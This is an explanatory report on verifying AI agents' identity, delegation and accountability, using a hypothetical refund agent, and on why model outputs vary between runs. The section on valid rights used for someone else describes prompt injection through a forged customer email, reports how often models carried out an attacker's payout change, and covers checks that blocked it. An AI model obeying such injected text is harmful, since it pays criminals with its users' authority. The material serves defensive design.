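BAID uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs a program and produces such a proof that it ran correctly. The operator first computes a commitment to the program, $C_P$, which serves as its fingerprint. Each proof then establishes that

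$$P(x_{pub}, x_{prv}) = y \quad \text{and} \quad \text{CommitProg}(P) = C_P$$

The proof shows that a program $P$ with the registered fingerprint took some public and private inputs and produced the output $y$. A modified program has a different fingerprint, so it cannot produce a valid proof even if the attacker has the agent's key. The agent's identifier combines $C_P$ with a hash of its security configuration, its user's identifier and a readable name. The user registers the agent's identifier on a blockchain.

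A session begins with a proof that the operator's face matches a stored template and another that the local configuration matches the registered hash. Each turn of the conversation then gets its own proof, which includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can skip, repeat or reorder turns without breaking the chain.

Lin and colleagues measured a prototype on an ordinary computer with an Apple M1 chip:

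| Step | Running the program | Creating the proof | Checking the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face check | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration check | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

Checking the proofs is fast, but creating them is slow. Proving this three-turn session took about 2 minutes 42 seconds. At the same rate, a 100-turn session would take more than an hour, and its final proof would be about 25 MB if the size keeps growing by about 250 KB a step. The paper's appendix predicts a constant size of 150 to 250 KB, but the paper's own measurements contradict this. The shop could wait 40 seconds before a large refund, but could hardly do so before every order lookup.

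The language model runs on another company's servers, and BAID treats its reply as outside data. The proof shows only that the reply arrived over an authenticated connection from a particular server, such as OpenAI's, and that the agent's program then processed it correctly. If the provider changed the model behind that address, every proof would still verify.

Zhou describes BAID as proving the model's entire computation, taking about 120 seconds per proof for a model with 7 billion parameters. This doesn't match the design or measurements of Lin and colleagues, so Zhou's claim to be about 690 times faster than BAID compares two different tasks. Zhou also credits BAID with establishing which model ran, but BAID does not do this for a remote model.

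Zhou's main objection is that an agent can discover a new tool while it is running, through the Model Context Protocol or a plugin registry, without any change to its program. The fingerprint $C_P$ is therefore the same before and after instance 17 gains a browser. Zhou is right about $C_P$, but BAID's identifier also includes the configuration hash, and Lin and colleagues describe a profile that lists the agent's capabilities and behavioural constraints. An operator could list the permitted tools in that profile and write the program to refuse all others, in which case the proof would cover the refusal. The objection holds for programs that accept whatever tools they find, as many agents' programs do.

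### Short-lived claims and trusted hardware

The Coalition for Secure AI takes a less exotic route and extends the identity systems that companies already have. It attaches signed claims about code and model to each agent's temporary identity. (The document also asks for a persistent identity that lasts for the agent's whole life. The two requirements are compatible if the agent's entry in the company's registry persists while its credentials expire.)

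For agents with riskier tasks, a signed manifest lists the code's hash, version and signer, and the agent must show at run time that the loaded code matches. A company's policy can require the same for the model. If the manifest is missing or the check fails, the agent can no longer take high-impact actions and the system starts revoking its credentials. The refund agent would qualify for the strictest controls because the Coalition puts financial operations in its highest risk class.

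This is more flexible than Zhou's rule because each service chooses which claims to check, so a new tool doesn't have to invalidate everything. The order system could ignore the browser while the payment service rejects any agent that has one. But a service with a lax policy accepts almost anything, and an investigator then has to find out what each service required at the time.

Somebody also has to produce the claims honestly. If the agent's program reports its own hash, a modified program can report the old one. Attestation by trusted hardware avoids this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's administrator. The Coalition for Secure AI outlines the process in four steps:

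1. The agent's code runs inside the protected area. Intel, AMD and ARM all make processors with one.
2. The hardware creates a key pair there and signs a statement, called a quote, that ties the key to a measurement (in effect a hash) of the loaded software.
3. An attestation service checks the quote and issues a short-lived credential.
4. The payment service verifies the credential and the attestation before it grants access.

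If someone modifies the program and restarts it, the measurement changes and the attestation service can refuse to issue a credential. The security chips in Drake's registry, by contrast, authenticate a machine regardless of what software it runs.

The measurement covers the software at the moment it loads. It doesn't cover a list of tools that the program downloads later, and Zhou notes that an agent with valid attestation can still acquire tools silently. The measurement also doesn't show that the program works correctly. A program that misreads 480 as 4,800 still produces a valid quote, and the attestation would only help to prove that this faulty version was running. The method also depends on trust in the chip's manufacturer and its supply chain.

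The shop's largest omission is again the model. The shop's server can attest to the program around the model, but the model runs on the provider's servers. The provider could attest to those servers and publish a hash of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would let customers confirm the exact model without seeing it. Suitable hardware exists, including NVIDIA's H100 chips, but Zhou writes that most hosted-model services do not have it available.

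### What a model name guarantees

When the shop uses a hosted model, it sends a request with the model's name and gets text back. It never has the weights, so it cannot hash them. The Coalition for Secure AI's glossary defines a model manifest as a signed file with the model's hash, version and approver, while the main text asks for the model's identifier, version and provider. The shop can supply what the main text asks for, but not the hash that the glossary requires.

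A model name identifies one fixed version if it refers to a snapshot, but the provider can point an alias at a different version. The two can look the same. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the dates starting with that generation. The company promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model ID and to release any update under a new one.

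OpenAI also uses a mixture of fixed model names and aliases. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new model versions under the name `chat-latest` on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so an agent that used that name all summer and autumn ran on at least four versions. OpenAI recommends its numbered models for production, but `gpt-5.6` is also an alias, which sends requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that snapshots let developers lock in a specific version, but the only snapshot it lists is the undated name `gpt-6-astra`. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes Gemini aliases that automatically move to the newest stable release.

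| Name in the log | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | One fixed snapshot |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | The latest dated snapshot of that model at the time of the request |
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | One fixed snapshot, despite having no date |
| `gpt-5.6` | An alias for `gpt-5.6-sol` |
| `chat-latest` | Whatever version OpenAI had assigned to it at the time |

A fixed snapshot still doesn't fix everything that affects the output. Anthropic says the software around the model can change, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI made a more noticeable change on 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It fixed a fault in how they processed images, kept the same model names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.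 If the refund agent reads photographed receipts, `gpt-6-sol` log entries from 24 and 26 September describe systems that may read the same receipt differently. The log therefore needs the time of each request as well as the model name.

Sometimes the name covers more than a model. In November OpenAI released healthcare configurations such as `gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare`, which pair a model with extra software for clinical questions and a special search index. OpenAI's Agents API also runs the program around the model for the customer, so a shop that used it could not hash the agent's main loop either.

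Comparing names can also produce false alarms. On Amazon's cloud, Claude Fable 5.2 can appear as `global.anthropic.claude-fable-5-2`, where `global.` describes how Amazon distributes requests among regions. A verifier that compares text exactly would report a different model if only that prefix changed.

The certificate should contain a snapshot, never an alias. If an agent has to use an alias, its program should look up the model ID the alias currently points to and record that ID with each request. Anthropic's *Mendapatkan Model*, an Indonesian-language page of its developer reference, describes a lookup that does this conversion. A small gap remains, since the provider could move the alias between the lookup and the request.

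Providers also shut down model snapshots. OpenAI set 10 December 2026 as the shutdown date for several dated GPT-5 models, and a developer who uses one of them asked in a forum post, *Clarification needed*, whether the undated name would remain available. Undated names can be shut down too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 1 December as the shutdown date for `chatgpt-image-latest`. An investigator who starts work in January on a refund from November may know exactly which model the agent used but be unable to run it.

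All of this depends on trusting the provider. A customer can look for undisclosed changes by regularly sending the same test questions and comparing the answers. How well that works depends on how repeatable the model's answers are, which varied widely among the nine models Zhou tested.

### Whether the prompt, memory and conversation belong to the identity

Zhou excludes the conversation and the agent's memories from the identity on principle. The model, tools and permissions determine which actions are possible, and they rarely change. The context (conversation, memories, user instructions) determines which of those actions the agent chooses, and it changes with every exchange. Zhou calls this the capability-context separation, and concludes that changes to capabilities need new approval while context needs to be well recorded. There is also a strong practical reason for the exclusion.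 If the conversation were part of the identity, instance 17 would become a different agent each time the clerk typed a sentence, and its certificate would be invalid before it could answer.

However, there is no such separation inside the model. Zhou accepts that tool definitions and user text are both just tokens there, so a sentence in the prompt can matter as much as a tool. Suppose someone deletes "ask the clerk to confirm any refund above 1,000 euros" from the shop's standing instructions. The certificate remains valid because the model, tools and permissions are unchanged, but the agent may now send 4,800 euros without asking.

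Other designs differ in what they include in an agent's identity. Lin and colleagues include behavioural rules and security policies in the configuration that they hash, so editing those rules changes the agent's identifier. The Coalition for Secure AI counts an agent's code, model version, tools, knowledge bases and configuration settings as static attributes, but treats its current task and the contents of its working memory as changing context.

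Even by Zhou's own reasoning, standing instructions seem to belong with the capabilities, because the operator writes them, they change infrequently, and all 40 instances share them. The shop could hash the template before the program fills in the date and the customer's name, and add that hash to the certificate. Every corrected typo would then require a new certificate, which is a nuisance, but nobody can tell from the hash alone whether an edit fixed a typo or deleted a safeguard, so somebody has to read the edit.

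The conversation belongs in the record of each step, where a hash can later show whether the text the shop produces is the text the model received.

Long-term memory is the hardest case because it persists across conversations but can change during any of them. Instance 17 might save a note in March that a manager allowed a refund above the limit, and act on it in November. By then, 40 instances that started as identical copies will have different memories, so a test of one is weak evidence about the others. Requiring approval for every note would make the memory nearly useless. A workable compromise is to leave private notes out of the certificate but save a copy of the memory, with its hash, at the start of each session. Notes shared by all the instances are more like standing instructions, so the shop should approve them before any agent uses them.

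## Linking an agent to the person or organisation responsible

Suppose the shop can prove that instance 17 sent the 4,800-euro refund, and which model and tools it used. Nobody can sue instance 17 or make it repay the money, because an agent is not a legal entity. A person or company has to answer for the refund, so the records have to identify who that is.

Chan and colleagues describe a binding that authenticates a legal identity and links it to the agent. Either step can fail while the other works. If a coworker uses the clerk's unlocked computer, the login is correctly linked to the agent, but the authentication identifies the wrong person. If all 40 instances share a token, the authentication may be correct, but the identity isn't linked to a particular instance.

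The obvious use of binding is accountability. Without binding, one person can pose as many, as did the fraudster who took millions of dollars from Spotify by streaming music he had generated through fake accounts. Binding can also make strangers more willing to deal with an agent, much as passengers are more willing to get into a car if the company has verified the driver. It can also provide evidence that an agent made a contract on a particular person's behalf.

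Chan and colleagues also list drawbacks of binding. Someone has to collect personal data, which thieves can steal. Less anonymity can expose people to harassment, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas, so binding may not suit every use of agents. Many services know their users only by a pseudonym, and no system comparable to user login exists between agents, or for other parties who take on some responsibility, such as insurers. Linking every mouse click to a person is probably infeasible, so Chan and colleagues ask whether to link groups of actions instead. For the refund agent, a natural group is one whole refund, from the clerk's request to the payment.

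### Developer, operator, user and approver

A log with a single "owner" field hides who did what. Suppose the shop requires a manager to approve refunds above 1,000 euros. At least four parties are then involved in the refund:

| Role | In this case | Evidence of their part |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that wrote the refund agent (another company trained the model) | The signature on the agent's code, and the model name in the log |
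| Operator | The shop | The certificate it issued to instance 17 |
| User | The clerk | The clerk's login |
| Approver | The manager | A record of the manager's decision |

If the log names the clerk as the "owner", it looks as if the clerk ordered a refund of 4,800 euros, when the clerk asked for 480. If it names the shop, nobody can tell whether a manager approved the payment. One person can also have several roles. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a home computer is its operator, user and approver.

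Chan and colleagues point out that the employee, the managers who review the agent's actions and the company may all share responsibility. The records can show what each of them did, but how to divide the blame is a matter for contracts and courts.

### How a token records delegation

The shop authorises the clerk to make refunds, and the clerk authorises the agent. The internet standard for recording the clerk's grant to the agent is token exchange, in which a program trades one access token for another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the clerk, so the payment service can't distinguish the agent from the clerk. With delegation, the token identifies both.

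For the refund, delegation would work as follows.

1. The clerk signs in and allows the agent to handle a refund. The shop's login server issues a token with the clerk as its subject and a limited scope, which is a list of permitted operations. A field called `may_act` can specify that instance 17 may act for the clerk.
2. Instance 17 sends this token to the login server, together with its own credential, the address of the payment service and the scope it wants.
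3. The server checks both credentials and its own policy, and issues a new token that identifies the clerk and instance 17.
4. Instance 17 starts a sub-agent to make the payment. The sub-agent exchanges instance 17's token, plus its own credential, for one with a narrower scope.
5. The payment service checks the sub-agent's token and decides whether to pay.

If instance 17 leaves out its own credential in step 2, the result can only be impersonation. The token from step 3 could look like this:

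```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "exp": 1794316080,
  "client_id": "refund-agent",
  "scope": "refund:read refund:create",
  "sub": "clerk-112@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/refund/de/17"
  }
}
```

The first three fields are the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. `sub` is the subject, here the clerk, and `act` is the actor, here instance 17. In step 4 the scope shrinks and the actor field gains a level:

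```json
{
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "sub": "clerk-112@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/refund/de/17/payment",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/refund/de/17"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one using the token, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes that `client_id` should always mean the registered software, `sub` the principal who gave the authority, and `act.sub` the agent using it. This would stop services from guessing one from another. None of these fields is for an approver, so the shop would still have to record the manager's approval separately.

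Neither token contains the figure 480. A scope is a list of words whose meaning each service defines, and `refund:create` permits a refund of 4,800 euros as well as one of 480. An investigator would have to conclude that the clerk's authority technically extended to 4,800 euros. To prevent this, the shop and the payment company would have to agree on a scope that includes the order number and a maximum amount.

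### What longer chains leave out

Suppose the payment sub-agent passes the job to a third agent, which converts currencies. The token then has three nested actors, but it lacks several things even though it looks like a complete history.

The nested entries contain identities but not expiry times, intended services or what each agent was allowed to do. If the sub-agent had a limit of 480 euros and the third agent somehow obtained one of 4,800, the final token would contain only the higher limit, so the investigator could not tell from it where the limit changed.

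The earlier agents also don't sign their entries. The login server writes the whole history, so a reader has to trust that server. Some implementations add another entry when the same agent exchanges its token twice, so three entries may represent only two agents.

Jones and colleagues call earlier actors in the chain "informational only" and require a service to consider just the current actor and the token's main fields when deciding whether to allow a request. If a compromised agent in the middle of the chain passed on the grant, the payment service is not supposed to refuse the request for that reason.

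Cancelling a grant is also unreliable, because an exchange creates no lasting connection between the old token and the new one. If the shop cancels the clerk's token at 14:04, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the shop's own software passes the cancellation on.

Inside one company, the remedy is fairly simple. The login server can log every exchange, with hashes of the old and new tokens and both scopes, so that an investigator can rebuild the chain. This is harder across companies because each has its own login server. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) observes that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or checking a chain. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) adds that each step should only narrow the authority, but that often only the issuer's own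 policy enforces this, and an outside company can't verify it from the token.

Prasad and colleagues propose six standard ways of handling chains, some of which disclose only part of the chain. These proposals are all Internet-Drafts. McGuinness's April version expired on 1 November 2026, and Prasad and colleagues' draft is due to expire on 17 December.

### Valid rights used for someone else

An agent can send money to a thief even when its delegation chain is correct. Suppose the shop receives a plausible customer email saying that the account for refunds has changed. Instance 17 reads the email and sends the next refund to the new account, which belongs to a criminal. The chain correctly records the clerk, the instance and the scope in the token, but it doesn't record the criminal whose wishes the agent carried out.

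In what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, a program with legitimate authority uses it for an outsider who has none. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, attributes the problem to confusing control over which tools an agent has with control over whether a particular call, with a particular amount and recipient, is allowed. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents (LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments) and found that all three provide the first control by default but none provides the second, though developers can add it themselves.

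In a demonstration with a simulated shop, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed model output that changed the payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code carried it out. The same call failed when it first had to pass through ScopeGate, a checking program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote. ScopeGate applies rules that the operator has set in advance:

- The tool must be on a list.
- Restricted values, such as the recipient's account, must be on an approved list.
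- The amount must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
- Where the rules require it, the request must carry a unique key, so that a repeat doesn't pay twice.

ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a rule or causes an error. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that learned the reason for each refusal and tried again. In a separate test, it allowed all 10 legitimate calls. An earlier version had accepted the value "not a number" as an amount, because that value is never greater than a ceiling. These tests were small and run by ScopeGate's own author, so they are evidence that the approach works but don't prove that it can't be bypassed.

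How often an agent attempts such a call depends heavily on its model. When the malicious text presented the action as necessary for the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average, and 15 leading models did so 19% of the time. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Newer models have replaced both, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The missing check in the toolkits is a separate problem that matters for any model that sometimes attempts the call.

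ScopeGate's rules, like the expected values in Okutomi's check, must come from an independent source. Otherwise, text that corrupts the model's request could corrupt the rules too. To find the criminal, an investigator needs a record of the text the model received and where it came from, because the delegation chain won't help.

### Who restarted the agent

After an incident, the approver's role becomes important again. Suppose a monitoring program halts instance 17 because its behaviour has drifted too far from an approved baseline. Somebody has to decide whether it may continue. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, proposes a record of that decision called an accountability proof block:

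$$APB = (E_s, D_h, \sigma_h), \qquad \sigma_h = \text{Sign}_{sk_i}\big(\text{canon}(E_s) \,\|\, \text{canon}(D_h)\big)$$

The evidence from the system, $E_s$, consists of a hash of the approved baseline, the measured drift, the time, a unique event number, a hash of the agent's actions so far and the cause of the halt. The human decision, $D_h$, consists of the person's identity, the choice (resume, refuse or recalibrate the baseline), the reason and the scope. The software puts both parts in a fixed format, and the person then signs them together, using the secret key $sk_i$. Attaching a manager's approval to different evidence would invalidate the signature, and the agent's software can't approve its own restart without a person's key.

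Fernandez tested this with a simulated agent in 10 runs of 1,000 steps, which produced 3,812 halts. An automatic recovery routine cleared 2,012 of them, and the other 1,800 each ended with a signed block, so every halt was resolved. No person took part in these decisions. A rule compared the drift with fixed thresholds, and the test software signed the result with the key of an imaginary approver called Alice. The rule approved all 1,800 restarts with the default thresholds. With stricter thresholds, it approved 1,037, refused 727 and recalibrated 36 times.

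The test therefore measured whether the record-keeping was complete, not human judgement. It also shows how a company could defeat the purpose of the block by keeping the manager's key on a server where software can use it. Every block would then verify, even if no manager had read anything.

Fernandez also tested tampering by making nine kinds of attack on each of 200 blocks, such as changing the evidence or forging the signature, and the verifier caught all 1,800 attempts. In a more informative test, Fernandez resubmitted one valid block 1,000 times. A check on the block's age accepted every copy, and only a check for repeated event numbers stopped the other 999. When two people had to sign, all 2,000 attempts with only one genuine key failed. Most of these results confirm that ordinary digital signatures work as designed.

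A valid block proves whose key was used to approve the restart, but not that the key's owner was entitled to approve it, so an investigator also needs the shop's list of authorised approvers for that day. The log that stores the blocks uses a chain of hashes that depends on a secret key. Anyone who has that key could remove a block and rebuild the chain. Outsiders can't check the chain without the key, so they have to trust whoever holds it.

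Not every failure would lead to a block. The monitor checks for gradual drift, so a single wrong refund might never halt the agent. In live tests, five of six open models crossed the threshold after 151 to 264 steps on average, and the sixth did not cross it within 500.

### The privacy objection

Identifiers that help an investigator trace a payment could also let services connect a person's activities in different parts of life. Flanagan (2026) raised this objection in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* on 1 December, after the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, but accepts that identifying agents can help to settle who is liable.

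Web tracking already does this, but agents can reveal more. An airline's website may learn that somebody looked at flights, while an agent's instructions may include the traveller's medical condition, budget and a job interview to be kept secret from their current employer. No single company needs all of that, but a shared identifier would let several companies combine their records, even if none of them had asked for a name. Flanagan also points out that a service can often check that an agent is authorised to do something without learning who authorised it.

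In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session on almost the opposite problem, tracing agents across organisations. Kühlewind argued that today's logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened, with no common way to correlate the user's intent, the delegation chain, the permissions and the resulting actions. Kühlewind proposed a shared format for audit records, and context that would travel with each request. The IETF declined the session request on 6 July, but according to Flanagan, a session under the same name took place at the November meeting.

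Both sides are talking about the same ability, because anyone who can trace the refund from the clerk through three companies can also trace the clerk. A design can still control who can make the connection, and when.

### Revealing identity only on demand

The shop could hide the clerk's name from the payment company. Jones and colleagues suggest that a token may sometimes identify only a pseudonymous user. The shop would replace `clerk-112@shop.example` with a random string, use a different one for each outside service, and keep the list that matches strings to names. The investigator then has to ask the shop for the name, and the shop may have the strongest reason to conceal it. To make later changes detectable, the shop could put a hash of the clerk's name combined with a long random number in each token. It would reveal both when asked, and anyone could check them against the hash. This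 check would not detect a name that was wrong when the shop first entered it.

An independent intermediary could instead hold the names of the people or organisations responsible for agents. Chan and colleagues compare this to an internet provider that identifies a customer for a criminal investigation. They leave open who should be allowed to request a name, and on what grounds.

China's planned national identity layer for agents divides the information linking an agent to a person between two government bodies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) calls this split-knowledge binding. A person proves their identity once, with a face check, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center a reference number for that person but no name. The person then registers each agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential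 confirming that a verified person is responsible for the agent. The Center can connect an agent to the reference number, which the ministry can connect to a name. Services that require accountability verify and store a proof with every call, but never learn the name or the number.

To trace an agent, an investigator would

1. get the stored proof from the service, which identifies the agent;
2. legally compel the State Information Center to hand over the reference number;
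3. legally compel the Ministry of Public Security to turn the number into a name.

He and colleagues compare this with two rival designs. In one, users keep their credentials in a digital wallet and choose what to disclose, as in the European Union's scheme. In the other, several parties hold shares of a cryptographic key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to reveal a name. The costs to an investigator differ considerably:

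| Design | How the investigator gets the name | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms kept by the shop | Asks the shop | The shop may be under investigation itself |
| Tokens with part of the chain | Asks each company that issued a token | Requests to several companies, perhaps in several countries |
| Independent intermediary | Asks the intermediary | Delay, and no answer if the intermediary rejects the request or has lost the data |
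| Wallet kept by the user | Asks the user | The user can refuse or disappear |
| Shared cryptographic key | Persuades enough key holders | The trace fails if too few are available |
| Split knowledge | Compels two agencies | Two legal orders, and victims can't trace the agent themselves |

The split protects a person from companies, and from a thief or a curious official at one agency. It offers little protection from the state, which can compel both agencies. No technical barrier blocks an improper request, the system doesn't notify the person traced, and no oversight body can combine the two agencies' logs to audit a complete trace. He and colleagues acknowledge all this and concede that a shared cryptographic key would resist abuse better, though the state would probably appoint the key holders too. They include staff of the institutions behind the system and the head of a company with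 a stake in it, so they are not neutral. They wrote before the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and report no operating data.

Even a successful trace may name the wrong person, because someone could pay a stand-in to pass the face check once and then register any number of agents. Sub-agents that use the same connecting software also share their parent's key, so a trace can identify the group but not which agent in it acted.

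Split knowledge also answers only part of Flanagan's objection. It hides the person's name, but each agent has the same public identifier everywhere, so services can still pool their records of what it did. If an agent books one household's appointments, those records will soon reveal whose agent it is. A person could use a separate agent for each part of life, but the State Information Center holds one reference number for all of them, so it would still know that they belonged to the same person.

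## Why the same request can give different results

Once the shop knows who was responsible for the 4,800-euro refund, it will want to know whether the agent would do it again. A hosted model can give different answers to identical requests, even at temperature 0, so if the shop sends the same text again and the answer is 480, it has learned little.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the causes of differing results into those inside the model's computation and those in the agent's program or the outside world. What the agent's developer can do about them depends mostly on who runs the model.

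| Cause | Can the developer see it? | Can the developer control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes, from the settings | By fixing the seed, if the model's server accepts one |
| Rounding in arithmetic | Only as small shifts in token probabilities, if the server returns them | Only on the developer's own server, by choosing the hardware and number format |
| Other requests in the batch | Not with a hosted model | Only on the developer's own server |
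| Changes to the served model | Only if the provider announces them or changes the model's name | Partly, by using a fixed snapshot |
| Tools and clocks | Yes, if the program logs what they return | In tests, but rarely in live use |
| Retries and parallel calls | Yes, if the program logs them | Mostly, because the developer's own program makes them |

### Random sampling

Sampling is the one cause that engineers put there on purpose. The draw is not truly random, though. It comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal write the model's reply $Y$ in two ways:

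$$Y \sim D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S)\big) \qquad\qquad Y = D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S),\, R\big)$$

$S$ is the agent's current state, including the conversation so far, $P_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities, and $D_\lambda$ is the sampling procedure with its settings. The left-hand formula describes a random draw. The right-hand formula adds $R$, the internal state of the random number generator, so the draw has only one possible result as long as the arithmetic also stays the same.

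On a busy server, a fixed seed may not make results repeatable, because the standard sampling routine can give different draws when the server handles several requests together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a solution in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Each request gets its own seed, which SGLang uses to compute noise for every candidate token. It adds the noise to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. The same scores and seed then give the same token, even at temperatures above 0.

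At temperature 0 there is no draw at all, yet replies still vary. The rest of the variation inside the model comes from arithmetic.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number, a standard format for decimals and very large numbers, holds about seven significant digits. Near 100 million it can represent only multiples of 8, so 100,000,001 becomes 100,000,000. The order of a sum then matters:

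$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

Language models usually run in a coarser 16-bit format called BF16. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because each small number is too small to change the total by itself. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

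A model does billions of additions for each token, and doing them in a different order slightly changes the final scores. This is usually harmless because the top candidate is well ahead. But suppose the refund agent's model is about to write the amount, and "480" has a score of 14.02 while "4800" has 14.01 (treating each amount as one token). If these are the only serious candidates, their probabilities are about 50.2% and 49.8%. A rounding error of 0.02 in one score can put "4800" ahead, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the customer would get ten times the correct refund.

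Yuan and colleagues found a similar near-tie in a real model. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. Each run produced its more probable word and continued from there.

One study tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. The software always chose the most likely token. Each test ran on 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. Across the set-ups, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

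That test has only 30 problems, so a 9-point difference is about three answers, and the text of the answers is better evidence than the score. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the same model's answers differed somewhere in their text between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit. So an outside investigator who reruns a model in BF16 on different hardware should expect different text, even if nobody has changed the model.

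Running everything in 32-bit arithmetic doubles the memory and the time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Higher precision makes reversals rare but can't rule them out, since the sums still depend on the order in which the numbers are added.

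### Other requests in the batch

A server runs requests from several customers through the model in a batch to keep its processors busy. The batch size changes with the traffic.

Researchers had measured variation at temperature 0 before they could explain it properly. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Berk Atil and colleagues repeated the same tests on the same models in 2024, accuracy could change by double-digit percentages. The final answers were often much more stable than the wording around them. Atil's group also found that longer outputs were less consistent.

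The operations that a model needs to produce text depend on the size of the batch, but they don't normally depend on which core of a graphics processor finishes first. A common explanation for varying results, which Yuan and colleagues repeat, is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and therefore add up their results in an unpredictable order. Horace He rejected this explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025. He multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time.

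Suppose a processor has 100 cores and has to add up a long row of numbers for each request. With 200 requests, each core can take two rows and add up each one from start to finish. With 5 requests, giving each row to one core would leave 95 cores idle, so the software cuts each row into pieces, has a different core add up each piece, and then adds the subtotals. This changes the order in which the numbers are added. A computation is batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch, and most of the fast routines for running models are not batch-invariant.

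This also explains why an engineer can truthfully call a server deterministic while its customers see varying answers. The server gives the same output whenever it processes the same batch of requests, but each customer knows only their own request and can't control the others in the batch.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match in full less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so an auditor would count this as a disagreement only if comparing text rather than facts. When the lab switched to batch-invariant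 routines, all 1,000 replies were identical.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern of long agreement followed by rapid divergence. They ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter model, first one at a time and then in changing batches, and compared 512 tokens of each reply. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, and some replies matched throughout. After the first difference, most replies had almost no further stretch of matching tokens.

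In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on four types of processor, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. They ran each of ten test questions 50 times, in batches of 2 to 16 with other, randomly chosen questions. They then compared the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token, up to the point where the runs diverged.

For about 90% of the candidates, the probability varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs. About 1% of them varied by as much as 5%. The larger changes were among candidates with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9, and the pattern was similar for all the models and processors. The scores themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the formula that turns scores into probabilities reduces the effect near 0 and 1. If a score changes by a small amount $\Delta z$, the probability changes by about

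$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

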